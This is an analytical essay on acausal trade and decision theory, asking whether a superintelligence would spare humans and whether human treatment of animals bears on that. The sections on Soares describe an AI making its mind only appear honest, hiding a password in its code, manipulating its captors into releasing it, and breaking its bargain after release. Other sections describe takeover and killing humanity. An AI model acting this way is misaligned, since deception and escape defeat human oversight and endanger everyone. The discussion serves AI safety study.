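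The last scene takes place on Earth in 2114. A man asks a sixty-year-old AI, the Demiurge, why no aliens colonized the planet in four billion years. The Demiurge says that it was the reason, because older machines stayed away for the sake of the AI that humans might build. This would explain why the sky looks empty, but a sky that older machines had disguised would look the same as an empty one, so astronomy provides no evidence for the story.

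### Objections from the story's readers

One reader noticed that the bargain suits machines with diminishing returns to resources. A machine with linear goals would rather have a 50.001 percent chance of the whole universe than be certain of half. The choice also depends on how sure a machine is that it is the stronger party. Suppose the bargain leaves the weaker party a tenth of everything, and fighting uses up no resources. A machine with linear goals then gains from the bargain only if it thinks it is probably the weaker party. A machine whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources gains unless it is more than about 86 percent sure of being the stronger.

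In practice fighting destroys resources, so even machines that value resources linearly have a reason to bargain. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, two evenly matched machines can each expect 40 percent of it from fighting and 50 percent from dividing it peacefully. Another reader pointed out that the weaker machine's share would then depend on how much it could destroy. It could demand half if it could wreck nearly all of its rival's star systems, but it would get nothing if it could wreck nothing. Humans facing a mature superintelligence would probably be in the latter position.

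A machine may also guess its rank better than Older Brother suggests. One created while the universe is young has good reason to think it is among the first. One reader expected that, as machines got better at such estimates and less averse to risk, the older party would get the whole gain from any bargain. Another expected very old superintelligences to be aggressive, and inferred from the Earth's survival that either none exist or they are still too far away to reach it. If these readers are right, the bargain least restrains the machines that could do the most harm.

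One reader proposed committing to the opposite policy of killing every younger machine and every species that might build one. Someone replied that a machine that did this might still meet an older one, so far away that neither had seen the other yet. Under a more careful version, a machine would make peace with every machine that already exists and conquer every species that hasn't built one. The reader who suggested this compared it to market collusion, in which firms stop fighting each other and keep new competitors out. This is a serious problem for humans, because the machines would keep everything they gain from the first half of Older Brother's bargain and drop the half that protects species like ours.

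Older Brother's threat is supposed to prevent this, but several readers thought it would not be carried out. If 9-tsiak destroys a species, the machine that species would have built never exists, so it cannot punish 9-tsiak. Only machines that do exist, and that judge 9-tsiak by how it treated others, could do so. They would have to fight a rival that had gained resources from the planets it conquered, on behalf of beings that were already gone.

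Hypothetical machines would also make conflicting demands. If 9-tsiak secretly steered a species toward different values, the machine that species later built would exist only because of the steering. A rule that served every possible machine would therefore require 9-tsiak both to interfere and to stay away.

A defender of the bargain could drop the threat and appeal to updatelessness. If 9-tsiak is updateless, it follows the rule it would have wanted before knowing whether anyone would build it. That rule would let its makers live, so it has a reason to spare young species. It would also have to be right about how older superintelligences think. As one reader observed, it made Older Brother out of its own assumptions, so it may have reached an agreement only with itself.

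### From bargains to a moral law

Alexander later extended the bargain to all possible universes in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), which he published on April Fools' Day so that he could claim to be joking. He borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematically consistent universe exists, and that simpler ones exist to a greater degree. He supposes that life in each universe eventually builds a superintelligence that takes over that universe. No signal can pass between universes, but each superintelligence could work out which other universes must exist and what the superintelligences ruling them want.

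Suppose one of these rulers wants to protect sentient beings and another wants paperclips. The paperclip maker leaves a small, undeveloped civilization alone, and in exchange the protector turns an uninhabited star in its own universe into paperclips. The civilization contributes nothing to this trade and depends on a third party that cares about the weak.

Alexander expects these trades to merge into a single pact, because averaging everyone's values is more efficient than negotiating each exchange. The treatment of weaker members then depends on how the pact weights each member's values. In his example of two machines merging their goals, a machine with a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them gets 60 percent of the weight. Under that rule, a party certain to lose would get no weight.

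Alexander suggests that the members might give the weak more weight than this because each member could have been weak, the same reasoning that leads an updateless agent to pay up after losing a coin toss. The pact would then maximize the total utility of all the entities willing to join it. He equates this with the moral law, at least as utilitarians understand it.

The equation overlooks the condition about being willing to join. Utilitarians count every being that can be happy or suffer, including those that could never understand a pact. Alexander does give reasons why the pact would care about mortals who are not full members:

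- Altruistic species will have built some of the superintelligences in it, and their altruism will become part of the average.
- A species may one day build a superintelligence that joins, and that superintelligence might insist that the pact should have treated its makers well.
- Mortals who do the pact's will in places it can't reach may earn provisional membership and a reward.

Chickens can't qualify under the second or third of these, so they would have to rely on the altruism of the members.

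Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a commentary on the essay, calls it plausible that many superintelligences will come to follow one law but predicts that the law will look alien. If most civilizations fail to give their machines the values they intended, most of the values averaged into the law will be mistakes. Some machines may never join, since one that starts out as a causal decision theorist may never turn itself into an agent that trades with other universes. It is also unclear whom the pact would count, because counting every entity rewards whoever breeds fastest, while counting one superintelligence per universe leaves out everyone else.

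### Norms in place of bargains

In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed "acausal normalcy", an account of acausal cooperation that relies on written arguments. He thinks that stories about partners who simulate each other get acausal cooperation wrong, because if civilization A simulates B while B simulates A, each simulation must contain another, without end. A written argument can refer to itself without this regress.

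He illustrates this with a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone cooperates, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose the parties cooperate whenever they can prove that a proof of cooperation would be enough to bring it about. In symbols, their policy is □(□x → x) → x. Cooperation follows in a few steps:

1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
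2. So if x is provable, "□x → x" is provable too: □x → □(□x → x).
3. Combining this with the policy gives □x → x.
4. Step 3 is itself a proof of "□x → x", so □(□x → x).
5. By the policy, x.

Critch's proposal does not require civilizations to simulate each other. One critic doubts that its proof-based logic is the right model for civilizations, because searching for proofs is intractable and the existing results concern simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma.

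Critch also thinks bargaining with one partner at a time is inefficient. A civilization would do better to work out what most others would approve of, since many of them might then reward it at once, and it would have some influence over what they approve of. He regards moral philosophy as a rough human attempt to work this out.

His main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, which should be crossed only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. His examples range from cell membranes and skin to garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Under this norm, aliens should get human consent before visiting Earth. This would be better for the weak than a handshake weighted by military strength, because people have boundaries however little power they have.

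But Critch does not think such norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and he denies that they solve the problem of AI safety. One commenter argued that the strong might ignore them because interest in cooperation falls as power grows. The powerless will cooperate to avoid being crushed, but a being that knew it was all-powerful would have no interest in cooperating. Uncertainty about rank reduces this effect, as would a custom of punishing offenders even when this harms the punisher. The commenter saw no reason why these should cancel the effect exactly, and concluded that shared norms should reflect the wishes of the powerful more than those of the weak, though by somewhat less than the difference in power would suggest.

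### The cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* does not depend on any particular account of how the norms arise. He thinks that a cosmic host probably exists, because there are several separate ways in which one could:

- The world may be a simulation, in which case it has at least one simulator.
- The universe may be infinite, and then it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. He thinks astronomical observation supports a universe that is infinite or at least immensely large.
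- Some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes.
- There may be a god or gods.
- Humans may themselves create superintelligences that become part of a host.

The host can have influence on Earth without being able to reach it. In the regions it controls, it can provide or withhold things that a distant superintelligence cares about, depending on how it predicts that superintelligence will behave. A machine that understood this would have a prudential reason to follow the host's norms, and in principle its reward would depend on its conduct. In the inequality for sparing, the host raises p, the chance that a stronger agent will decide the machine's fate.

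Bostrom also gives moral reasons to respect cosmic norms. The norms might be part of what morality consists of. Even if they aren't, a newcomer may owe them some deference, just as a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else wants it open. And if there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, the host is likely to know them better than humans do. A superintelligence with no moral motives would have only the prudential reason to respect the norms.

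That prudential reason may not last. Bostrom compares it to choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, before learning one's place in the world. He notes that a better-informed human civilization might lose the kinds of uncertainty that gave it a reason to comply. The same could happen to a superintelligence that surveyed its surroundings and found no one stronger.

He leaves the content of the norms almost entirely open. The host might give each civilization one vote, or allot votes by energy or power, and he thinks a newcomer should not insist on the system it prefers. Bostrom (2022) had offered some guesses in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*: avoid harming things the host probably cares about, cooperate, secure resources for the host's purposes, and be modest. None of these is specifically about humans. The later paper says that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other terrestrial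 beings may be objectionable and unwise. It also describes an extreme case, a superintelligence so obedient that it would shut itself down if it judged that the host preferred it gone. Presumably it would also eliminate humans if it judged that the host preferred that.

A critic writing in early 2026, who has also tested what language models say about cosmic norms, asked how they could form in the first place. On the critic's definition, a norm lasts because several parties expect each other to comply and can hold each other to it. If the strong can impose a rule at almost no cost, it is domination. The critic considers three ways in which norms might arise between civilizations:

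- Contact: civilizations that meet could negotiate, trade or threaten each other, but each could check little beyond the other's borders.
- Influence: a civilization might shape regions that it does not rule, if this is cheaper than conquering them.
- Correlation: civilizations that never meet might adopt the same policy because they reason alike, though very different minds may not.

The problem with contact for humans is that a superintelligence would deal with its makers deep inside its own territory, where neighbours would find its behaviour hardest to check. Correlation requires no checking, but the critic considers it the most speculative of the three. The critic also doubts that all advanced civilizations would want to influence distant regions. Some might hide, and others might lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computation more efficient.

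### Which weak beings the norms would protect

Older Brother wants 9-tsiak to spare species because they might build superintelligences. Once humans have built one, its existence no longer depends on them, so the protection weakens just when they first have a superintelligence to fear. They could still build a second one with different goals, so a strict reading of 9-tsiak's promise would continue to cover them. But the first machine would then be protecting a potential rival on its own planet, so it would have more reason than any distant machine to break the promise. The bargain doesn't explain why humans live well under the Demiurge in the story, and the simplest explanation is that they built it to be kind.

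Chickens are not going to build a superintelligence, but 9-tsiak's promise extends to any star system that could produce an intelligent species. It would therefore have protected all the animals that lived on Earth before humans, as possible ancestors of a machine's makers. The promise protects lineages, so a superintelligence could satisfy the reason behind it by leaving one flock undisturbed and doing as it liked with the other billions of birds. Even that flock's descendants could build a machine only if the superintelligence already on the planet let them, so they have hardly any potential to protect. The bargain also gives nobody a reason to punish humans for how they treat chickens, since no future machine depends on the chickens' survival.

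Critch's norm of respecting boundaries looks more promising for animals, since a chicken's skin is a boundary, but it needs a further test of whose boundaries count. Bacteria have membranes, and a rule that protected every cell would forbid handwashing. If the test is the ability to understand a request and consent to it, chickens fail, and a superintelligence might set the standard of understanding high enough that humans fail too.

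The critic of the cosmic host drew up a short list of norms that civilizations might share. These norms would give some weight to every being whose welfare matters morally, including chickens, and would put preventing extreme suffering first. However, the critic had in mind civilizations that are already cooperative and care about the wider universe. Bostrom mentions that the host may care about animals, but doesn't argue that it does.

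*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post from April 2025, proposes a reason for powerful AIs to protect all weaker agents, including animals. A reader asked how an AI could know that its superiors wanted it to be kind to humans rather than to octopuses, or to rocks, which beings made of crystal might care about most. The author replied that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since the 10²² stars it could eventually reach have room for everyone. The reader answered that the room would run out if the AI interpreted "agent" loosely enough or included agents that don't exist yet.

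The reader granted that kindness to existing agents is a fairly simple rule. A machine guessing at its superiors' wishes might therefore think of it early and set aside some fraction of the universe to follow it. A rule that simple makes no exception for creatures without prospects, so it would protect chickens on the same terms as humans.

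## Whether the stronger party's payoff depends on sparing the weak

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, rejects an assumption behind many of the hopes described so far, that a machine with a sophisticated decision theory would be inclined to cooperate with weaker minds. He thinks this misreads the theory. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), he argues that an agent following functional decision theory does not value cooperation for its own sake. It cooperates with a similar agent in a prisoner's dilemma because it gets more of what it wants that way. If it wants paperclips and can get more of them by taking humans apart, it will do so.

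### Boxes, rocks and bargains

Soares starts with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A being called Omicron puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another without predicting the agent's choice, then lets the agent take either or both. An agent that follows functional decision theory leaves the thousand dollars in the original problem, but here it takes both boxes, because the million is there whatever it does.

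This illustrates the dependence condition. Even a predictor barely better than chance makes the bracketed term large enough to justify leaving the thousand dollars, but with Omicron the term is zero.

Soares then imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent gets 5 by defecting against the rock and 3 by cooperating, so it defects. People who would cooperate no matter how they expected the other side to treat them are in the rock's position, and dairy cows are roughly in it too. A cow gives milk regardless of what the farmer will do when her yield falls, so the farmer can send her to slaughter at that point without losing any of the milk she has already given.

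In the example closest to real life, humans have locked up an AI that wants to make paperclips. They seem to have bargaining power, because the AI gets nothing while it is locked up, and they offer to release it in exchange for half of the reachable universe. After examining its code, they still can't tell whether it would keep the bargain, so they put the chance at 50 percent. That gives them a quarter of the universe in expectation, which is more than they hope to get from the next lab's AI, so they release it. But the same reasoning would have led them to release an AI that planned to break the bargain, and that AI would end up with twice as many paperclips.

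Suppose the humans release an AI that would keep the bargain with probability k and one that would break it with probability t, and that they ask for a share s of everything. Keeping the bargain is worth k(1 − s) to the AI and breaking it is worth t. So it keeps the bargain only if

(k − t) / k > s

To get half the universe, humans must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. If they are guessing, the two probabilities are equal, and the AI does better by cheating however little they ask for. An AI that follows causal decision theory would cheat in any case, since once it is free it cannot affect whether humans released it. An AI that follows functional decision theory considers what humans would have done if it were going to betray them, and it keeps its word only if they would have been sufficiently less likely to release it.

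An honest AI would have good reason to make its mind easy for humans to read, but Soares points out that it has an even better reason to make its mind only look that way. It could hide a password in an obscure part of its code that an alien superintelligence would find and humans would not, and then keep its bargains only with those able to find it. He also doubts that humans would get as far as bargaining, because he expects a superintelligence to manipulate them into letting it out.

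Competition between labs makes the humans' position worse. One reader imagined humans demanding half the universe from the paperclip maker while another lab was building an AI that wanted staples. The first AI could refuse and stay locked up, on the understanding that the second, once free, would turn three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs would do better than under the humans' terms.

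Soares adds that if humans could inspect an AI and confirm that it would keep a bargain to use half the universe well, they would not need the bargain, because they could more easily build an AI that would do good unconditionally.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, recalled in the comments that Yudkowsky had once seemed more hopeful. Yudkowsky had suggested in an old discussion that smart players would cooperate with less smart ones, because the less smart players would otherwise foresee their defection. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant less smart players who could still simulate the smarter ones faithfully, and had not realized that the discussion was about humans. This fits Soares's argument, since a party that can foresee betrayal can make its own choice depend on whether it will be betrayed.

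### Confidence to one part in 10²⁴

Humans might ask for much less than half the universe, such as a single star system, which Soares estimates to hold about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe's resources. Under the inequality, the AI should grant that request if (k − t)/k is greater than 10⁻²⁴. Soares thinks a superintelligence could still be sure enough to refuse, and that it would need only as much evidence as about 75 independent coin tosses provide.

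He is slightly off. The chance that 75 tosses all land heads is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 3.8 × 10²², which is 26 times too high. The AI would need 80 tosses to reach 1 in 10²⁴, since 10²⁴ is about 2^79.7.

Whether the evidence is independent matters much more than five extra tosses. The AI could scan the brains of the people who released it and confirm that they had examined the wrong part of its code. Each finding like this would make it surer that they had no idea what it would do. But more scans would not remove a doubt that affects every scan, such as whether the AI has the right theory of how its choice relates to those people's choice. If the chance that this theory is wrong were one in a trillion, the AI could not get its total doubt anywhere near 10⁻²⁴.

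Soares could answer that doubt alone is not a reason for the AI to give humans a star. If the AI has misunderstood how the two choices are related, the humans' decision might have depended on its honesty in either direction, or on something else. His argument is weaker when he imagines the AI using resources on the scale of a star to study humans. That would use as much as giving them the star, so gathering the evidence would have to take fewer resources or serve some other purpose.

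Humans are presumably at least slightly better than chance at telling good AIs from bad ones, and Soares agrees. But he says the AI will ask whether, in its own case, these people's decision depended on its code leading it to give them something in return. If it can see that they never examined the relevant part of the code, their general skill is irrelevant.

### A population of punishers

Soares allows one exception. Suppose that a tenth of the players an agent might meet are rocks, and the rest are punishers, who cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and a rock. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 in every game. One that exploits the rocks gets 5 in a tenth of its games, but the punishers defect against it, so it gets 1 in the rest and averages 1.4. With these payoffs, sparing the rocks is better if punishers make up more than half of the players.

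Soares weights the players by their resources, because a punisher with nothing to offer cannot make the agent regret anything. In his scenario the humans control half the reachable universe, and he doubts that all the aliens who might object to exploiting the humans could offer that much in trade. He also doubts that there are many such aliens. He thinks the way to avoid exploitation is to stop being a "rock", a player that cooperates whatever the other does, and that cooperating with rocks is no great virtue. One reader thought aliens might be able to offer the AI many universes' worth of what it wants, unless its goals conflict with everyone else's.

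*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that an AI could have reason to preserve humanity under several decision theories, as long as it gives a non-negligible probability to future observers such as aliens, their AIs or simulators. These observers would also have to treat a merciful AI better than a ruthless one. The argument from precedent addresses whether those who actually meet the AI would do so.

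A 2025 forum post, *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, proposes a radio broadcast asking aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promising that humans would do the same for AIs that aliens built. Readers objected that the aliens are too far away and that the broadcast would take too much energy. A supporter compared the plan to shouting through an open window that Jack is in your room and about to kill you. You don't know whether there are police outside, but you hope that Jack will reconsider. However, a superintelligence would be better than Jack at working out who could hear, and the aliens would still need a reason to enforce the rule.

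### The price of sparing humans

Some of Soares's critics accept his argument about half the universe but reject it for very small shares. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano did so in reply to a later post by Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He noted that humanity would willingly spend a trillionth of its resources, about 100 dollars a year, on many causes, including respect for gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks that even unusual arguments from decision theory are strong when sparing humans would take such a small share of an AI's resources.

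Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, argues that most of what an AI would lose by sparing humans comes from delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans, and he thinks keeping humans alive would probably slow it by less than a month. He estimates that preserving the Earth would lose the AI under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, and that keeping humans only as digital minds would lose it perhaps a trillionth. Both losses are far larger than Soares's star system, because a delay at the start holds up the whole expansion.

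The table uses the same inequality to show how sure the AI would have to be that its choice made no difference before it could refuse each request.

| What the AI would give up | Share of its resources | Confidence needed to refuse, in coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Half the reachable universe | 1/2 | 1 |
| The delay from preserving the Earth | 10⁻⁹ | 30 |
| The cost of keeping humans as digital minds | 10⁻¹² | 40 |
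| One star system, with no delay | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 |

So the critics are right that a small request is harder to refuse, although a low price still doesn't provide a payment.

A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that a galaxy is a lot to give up, even if it is only a billionth of the total. Someone who values peaches at 5 dollars and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cares enough to set aside a small fixed share of its resources, however much that share would buy. Such an AI would already have some concern for humans, so no one would need to offer it anything in return.

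Diminishing returns also help less than one might expect. If a machine's satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, giving up a tiny share s lowers its satisfaction by a fraction s/2 instead of s. That adds one coin toss to each of the last three rows of the table. A star would become negligible only if the machine's goal were almost completely satisfied. Soares considers such an AI, which mainly wants to defend its own reward signal, and grants that humans could get an asteroid from it more easily than a star. But an AI that has nearly all the matter it can use would have little reason to trade for more, so anyone bargaining with it would have to offer something it still lacked, such as safety from a stronger rival.

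### Who could afford to pay

Other humans are one possible source of a reward for sparing us. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, and in some of them humans may build a safe AI. A reader suggested that humans in those branches could make paperclips there in exchange for an AI sparing humans in ours.

Soares replied that the survivors could get more by using the same resources for their own flourishing. He added that they would have trouble working out which AIs to trade with, since the AIs in the doomed branches would have many different goals. He conceded that they might devote some stars to a mixture of likely AI goals and, in return, get an asteroid for humans in many branches.

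In the comments on David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Soares argued that the deal depends on whether the survivors have enough resources to make it worthwhile for the AI. He argued that the people most like us, whose branches split from ours just before the disaster, are nearly all dead too. More distantly related species may have survived in greater numbers, but they have far more doomed civilizations to rescue. If the survivors' branches carry only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight of the doomed ones, they could not get a single star by trading an entire universe. Greenblatt was more optimistic. He thought that a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep humans from being killed, and his naive guess was that evolved life controls about half of all resources.

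Noosphere89 (2022) argued in *Logical Decision Theories* that the supply of surviving humans who can bargain with hostile AIs cannot run out, because an infinite multiverse contains infinitely many of both. On this view, the two sides tie and get half each. A commenter called interstice answered that infinite numbers do not determine how to divide anything, and that some ways of weighting the two sides could give them unequal bargaining power. Noosphere89 also expects that researchers will learn to read enough of an AI's mind to avoid being fooled into a deal. This is a better reply to Soares than the argument from infinity because it would separate k from t, although Soares would say that researchers should use that ability to build a friendly AI.

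To win the argument about small shares, Soares would have to show that the combined offers of all possible trading partners, discounted by the chance that those partners don't exist, come to less than about a billionth of what the AI could otherwise get. He asks why anyone would give up resources to have humans spared rather than to have giant gold obelisks built. That is a fair question, but it doesn't show that the offers would be so small. His critics have to show that kind and wealthy strangers exist, that they can tell or predict whether this AI spared its makers, that they would withhold what they offered if it did not, and that they would offer more than anyone who wants something else done with the Earth.

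Greenblatt thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that trade would give AIs reason to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. That estimate assumes that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. Both assumptions are among the main points in dispute.

### The sale of stored minds

Soares's own suggestion is that an AI about to kill humans might first scan their brains and keep the records, in case it later met aliens who would pay for them in paperclips. The aliens might revive the people and give them a small region of space to live in. This suggestion does not rely on predictions about distant strangers, and the dependence condition holds even for an AI that uses causal decision theory, because the aliens pay only if they get the records. But the AI can keep the records and earn the payment without sparing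 anyone.

Soares calls this charity because the aliens would be paying out of compassion for a reckless species that had done nothing for them, and the AI would only be selling minds it had stored. He thinks anyone hoping for help from other universes should consider this possibility first. Both kinds of help depend on the kindness of strangers, but help from another universe also requires a bargain between parties who never meet, which gives people more chances to fool themselves. In his reply to Christiano, he called the sale of stored minds plausible and said he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

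Buyers might want stored records of humans rather than living ones. A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that records would appeal to the widest range of buyers, since the AI could rebuild people and their solar system from them later. Some buyers might prefer an untouched copy to a population that had spent millions of years in confinement. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that humans would consider nearly as bad as death. A reader of Soares's post argued that aliens who think a person survives only if the body does would have reason to trade for living people. The same reader warned that other aliens might have frightening plans for the minds they bought, and that an AI that wanted only paperclips would sell to whoever offered the most.

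## Whether human treatment of animals is evidence of how humans will be treated

Humans have power over animals, as a superintelligence might over humans. Some people hope that treating animals kindly bears on how a superintelligence will treat humans. Ákos Kőrösi described the idea in a January 2025 comment on *Ethical Veganism is Wrong*, by the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman. He suggested that a decision theory might tell agents not to harm less capable beings, and to retaliate against anyone who does, because similar but more capable agents would then leave them alone. He added that he didn't seem to live by such a theory and wasn't sure it was coherent.

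### Cause, evidence and shared procedure

People who hold this hope may mean that kindness to animals helps cause a merciful AI, that it is a sign of one, or that the same decision procedure determines both how humans treat animals and how the AI treats humans.

The forum post *Veganism is necessary* makes a causal argument. Its author expects whoever controls the first superintelligences to have no practical need of anyone else, so everyone else will live well only if the people in control want to protect the powerless for its own sake. The author calls this ethic "generalized veganism" and takes the state of farm animals as proof that few people hold it. In the comments, the author denies having in mind an acausal deal in which the AI judges humans. The author worries that an AI will do what its owners want, and that its owners will care as little about powerless humans as most people do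 about pigs.

One reader replied that engineers might align a superintelligence to the flourishing of *Homo sapiens* alone. It would look after pets and parks because people like them, and it would not expect omnivores to be vegans. The author granted that this was possible but doubted that powerful people would build it. Designers who could make a machine care about suffering could presumably make it care about humans directly, and people could then go on eating animals without endangering themselves. If alignment fails, the author expects "some random optimizer", whatever the builders' ethics. This causal route is therefore a way to avoid building an indifferent superintelligence, but it would not give such a system a reason to show mercy.

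Kindness to animals could also be evidence that humans will be treated mercifully, without causing that treatment. A civilization that takes care with animals may also be the sort that takes care with its machines. One reader of the post wrote that human virtue would not help, and another answered that "helping" is a causal term, whereas the post had only treated virtue as evidence of a good outcome. The first reader replied that the post was urging people to be virtuous so that the outcome would become more likely. A causal decision theorist would call that reasoning confused, but an evidential decision theorist does choose actions based on what they are evidence of.

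The shared-procedure claim is closest to superrationality. If the same reasoning determines how a human treats hens and how a machine treats humans, the two choices match, even if the machine never learns what the human did.

### What the link is worth

Let h be your credence, or degree of belief, that one procedure settles both choices. Let s be the chance that the AI spares humans if the choices are unconnected. Then

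P(spared, given that you spare animals) = h + (1 − h)s

P(spared, given that you do not) = (1 − h)s

The difference between the two chances is exactly h, whatever the value of s. If h = 0.001 and s = 0.2, the chances are 0.2008 and 0.1998. Here h plays the same role as r in the superrational argument, but with the human in the machine's place and the machine in the superior's place.

A value of 0.001 could come from multiplying three one-in-ten chances: that the AI gives weight to correlated choices, that its choice about humans is the same kind as yours about animals, and that you and the AI reason similarly about such choices. Nobody has measured any of these chances.

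Even a number this small could matter. A person who expects forty more years of life if the AI spares humans would gain 0.001 × 40 years, or about 15 days. Many people would give up more than that to keep eating meat, but some would not. For a person who cares about all eight billion humans, the gain would be eight million lives.

A causal decision theorist gives the 0.001 no weight, because the choice of dinner does not affect the machine's reasoning. Evidential and functional decision theorists both count it, but only the evidential theorist also counts links that come from a common cause.

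| Link between kindness to animals and a merciful AI | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness shapes the AI's values | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Something else causes both | Does not count | Counts, unless other knowledge removes it | Does not count |
| One procedure settles both | Does not count | Counts | Counts |

### Screening off

The evidence from a common cause can look much stronger than h. Suppose that a quarter of civilizations are caring and the rest are careless. A caring civilization has a 60 percent chance of sparing its animals and a 50 percent chance of being spared by the AI it builds. For a careless one, both chances are 10 percent. Overall, a civilization's chance of being spared is 20 percent, as before. An observer who knew only how a civilization treated its animals would put that chance at 37 percent if it spared them and 15 percent if it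 did not. That gap is more than two hundred times h.

The gap disappears once the observer knows which kind of civilization it is. In a caring one, the chance is 50 percent whatever happens to the animals. Knowing the kind of civilization "screens off" what happens to the animals, meaning that it makes this information uninformative.

The evidential reply to the harmless-smoking puzzle works this way, since smokers who have noticed their craving learn nothing more about the gene from smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the craving. Oesterheld adds that someone who abstains after reading the research and applying a decision theory is acting on the research, so the choice is not evidence about the gene. Similarly, wet grass is not evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler was on.

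Someone who gives up meat to get good news about AI is in the same position. The decision comes from an argument about AI, so it is weak evidence of whether the civilization is caring. Ordinary meat-eaters also know roughly why they eat meat: they like it, they grew up with it, and it is cheap. Full knowledge of one's own motives would remove the evidence from a common cause. So would full knowledge of how the AI was built, since a training record is better evidence about a machine than what its designers eat. People know their own motives fairly well, but they know very little about how a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet will be built. I expect most of the 22-point gap to disappear, but probably not all of it.

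Screening off weakens the evidence less when two agents share a decision procedure. Oesterheld points out that one agent's choice then implies the other's, without a gene causing both. Even if you read all of an exact copy's code, you wouldn't know what it will do until you had worked out what you will do. But reading the AI's code could show that it doesn't reason as you do, and h would then fall to zero.

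### One person among eight billion

The machine's policy may resemble humanity's collective policy more than any one person's. Suppose its chance of sparing humans rises in proportion to the number of people who spare animals, and is 0.001 higher if everyone spares them than if no one does. In a population of 8 billion, each additional person who spares animals then raises that chance by 1.25 × 10⁻¹³.

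An evidential agent can also count the people whose choices correlate with hers. If her abstaining leads her to expect one percent more of humanity to abstain, the gain is 0.00001, or about three and a half hours of life over forty years. Even one percent is a high estimate, because she already knows from surveys and meat sales roughly how many people abstain. As with the postal worker's forecast, when she has good information about others, her own choice gives her little further evidence about what they will do.

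People disagree about whether human choices are linked in this way. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* treats virtues such as honesty as a recognition that one's choices are correlated with other people's. A commenter replied that not many people base their decisions on thoughts like "if everyone thought like me, democracy would fall apart".

Oesterheld cites an experiment by psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that offers the post some support. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, 97 percent of players defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84 percent when they knew the other had cooperated. When they didn't know the other's choice, only 63 percent defected. That pattern would make sense if players treated their own cooperation as a sign of the other's, which is pointless once they know what the other chose. The usual explanation is that the players were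 irrational. Oesterheld leans toward thinking that people have no strong acausal intuitions in daily life, and that those who take acausal reasoning seriously are therefore not strongly correlated with the average person.

If a person replies that her choice is correlated directly with the machine's, so everyone else's choices don't matter, she has to explain why the machine's choice would match hers and not that of an equally thoughtful neighbour who read the same argument and still ate meat.

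### What counts as the same choice

Oesterheld uses an example to show that people are good at seeing which features of one choice carry over to another. If Anna injures her right arm and bandages it, we expect Bob, who has injured his left arm, to bandage his left arm, not his right arm or Anna's. He compares the general problem to finding the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics, which nobody knows how to do precisely. For correlations, though, he thinks there is a correct answer, so a person who hopes for mercy can't just pick the description of her choice that suits her.

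Human dealings with animals offer several candidates.

| What humans do | The nearest equivalent for an AI | What would be evidence of mercy |
|---|---|---|
| Kill animals for food | Use human bodies or minds as material | Giving up meat |
| Clear habitat | Take the Earth's land and sunlight | Leaving land wild |
| Keep pets | Keep a few humans in comfort, under control | Nothing, since pets aren't free |
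| Protect species | Preserve a small human population | Protecting whole populations, not just samples |

Most scenarios in which an indifferent superintelligence kills humans resemble clearing habitat, because it wants the matter and energy and people are in the way. By that comparison, a vegan who buys a large house on drained marshland provides less favorable evidence about how humans will be treated than a hunter who pays to keep the marsh. One reader of *Veganism is necessary* preferred the term "generalized wildlife conservation" for a similar reason, arguing that giving up meat mostly changes which animals come to exist rather than saving existing ones, whereas humans want to survive and thrive.

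Hoffman goes further, arguing that buying farmed meat brings more animals into existence, and that people who find domestic animals' existence repugnant and act to end it are committing aggression against those animals. If he describes the choice correctly, a machine that treated humans as a vegan movement treats animals would gently stop them from having children. If you divide your 0.001 equally between this description and the one on which veganism is mercy, the two halves cancel, and giving up meat is not evidence either way about how humans will be treated.

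Hoffman's argument is a poor defence of the worst farms, because a machine that bred humans for use in the same conditions would not be sparing them either. One of his readers pointed to broiler chickens that grow too fast to support their weight, and Hoffman conceded that these birds have serious welfare problems.

Another reader of *Veganism is necessary* objected that humans also kill enormous numbers of video game characters, and that a machine might see little difference between a game character and a human. The reader compared this to Pascal's wager, which supports every possible god equally well. The author replied that the post had never relied on a machine that judges humans, and that in a future with enough computing power, the beings inside games might deserve concern too. That answer works for a post about builders' values, but the objection still applies to a person relying on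 h, because the same 0.001 must be divided among more candidates.

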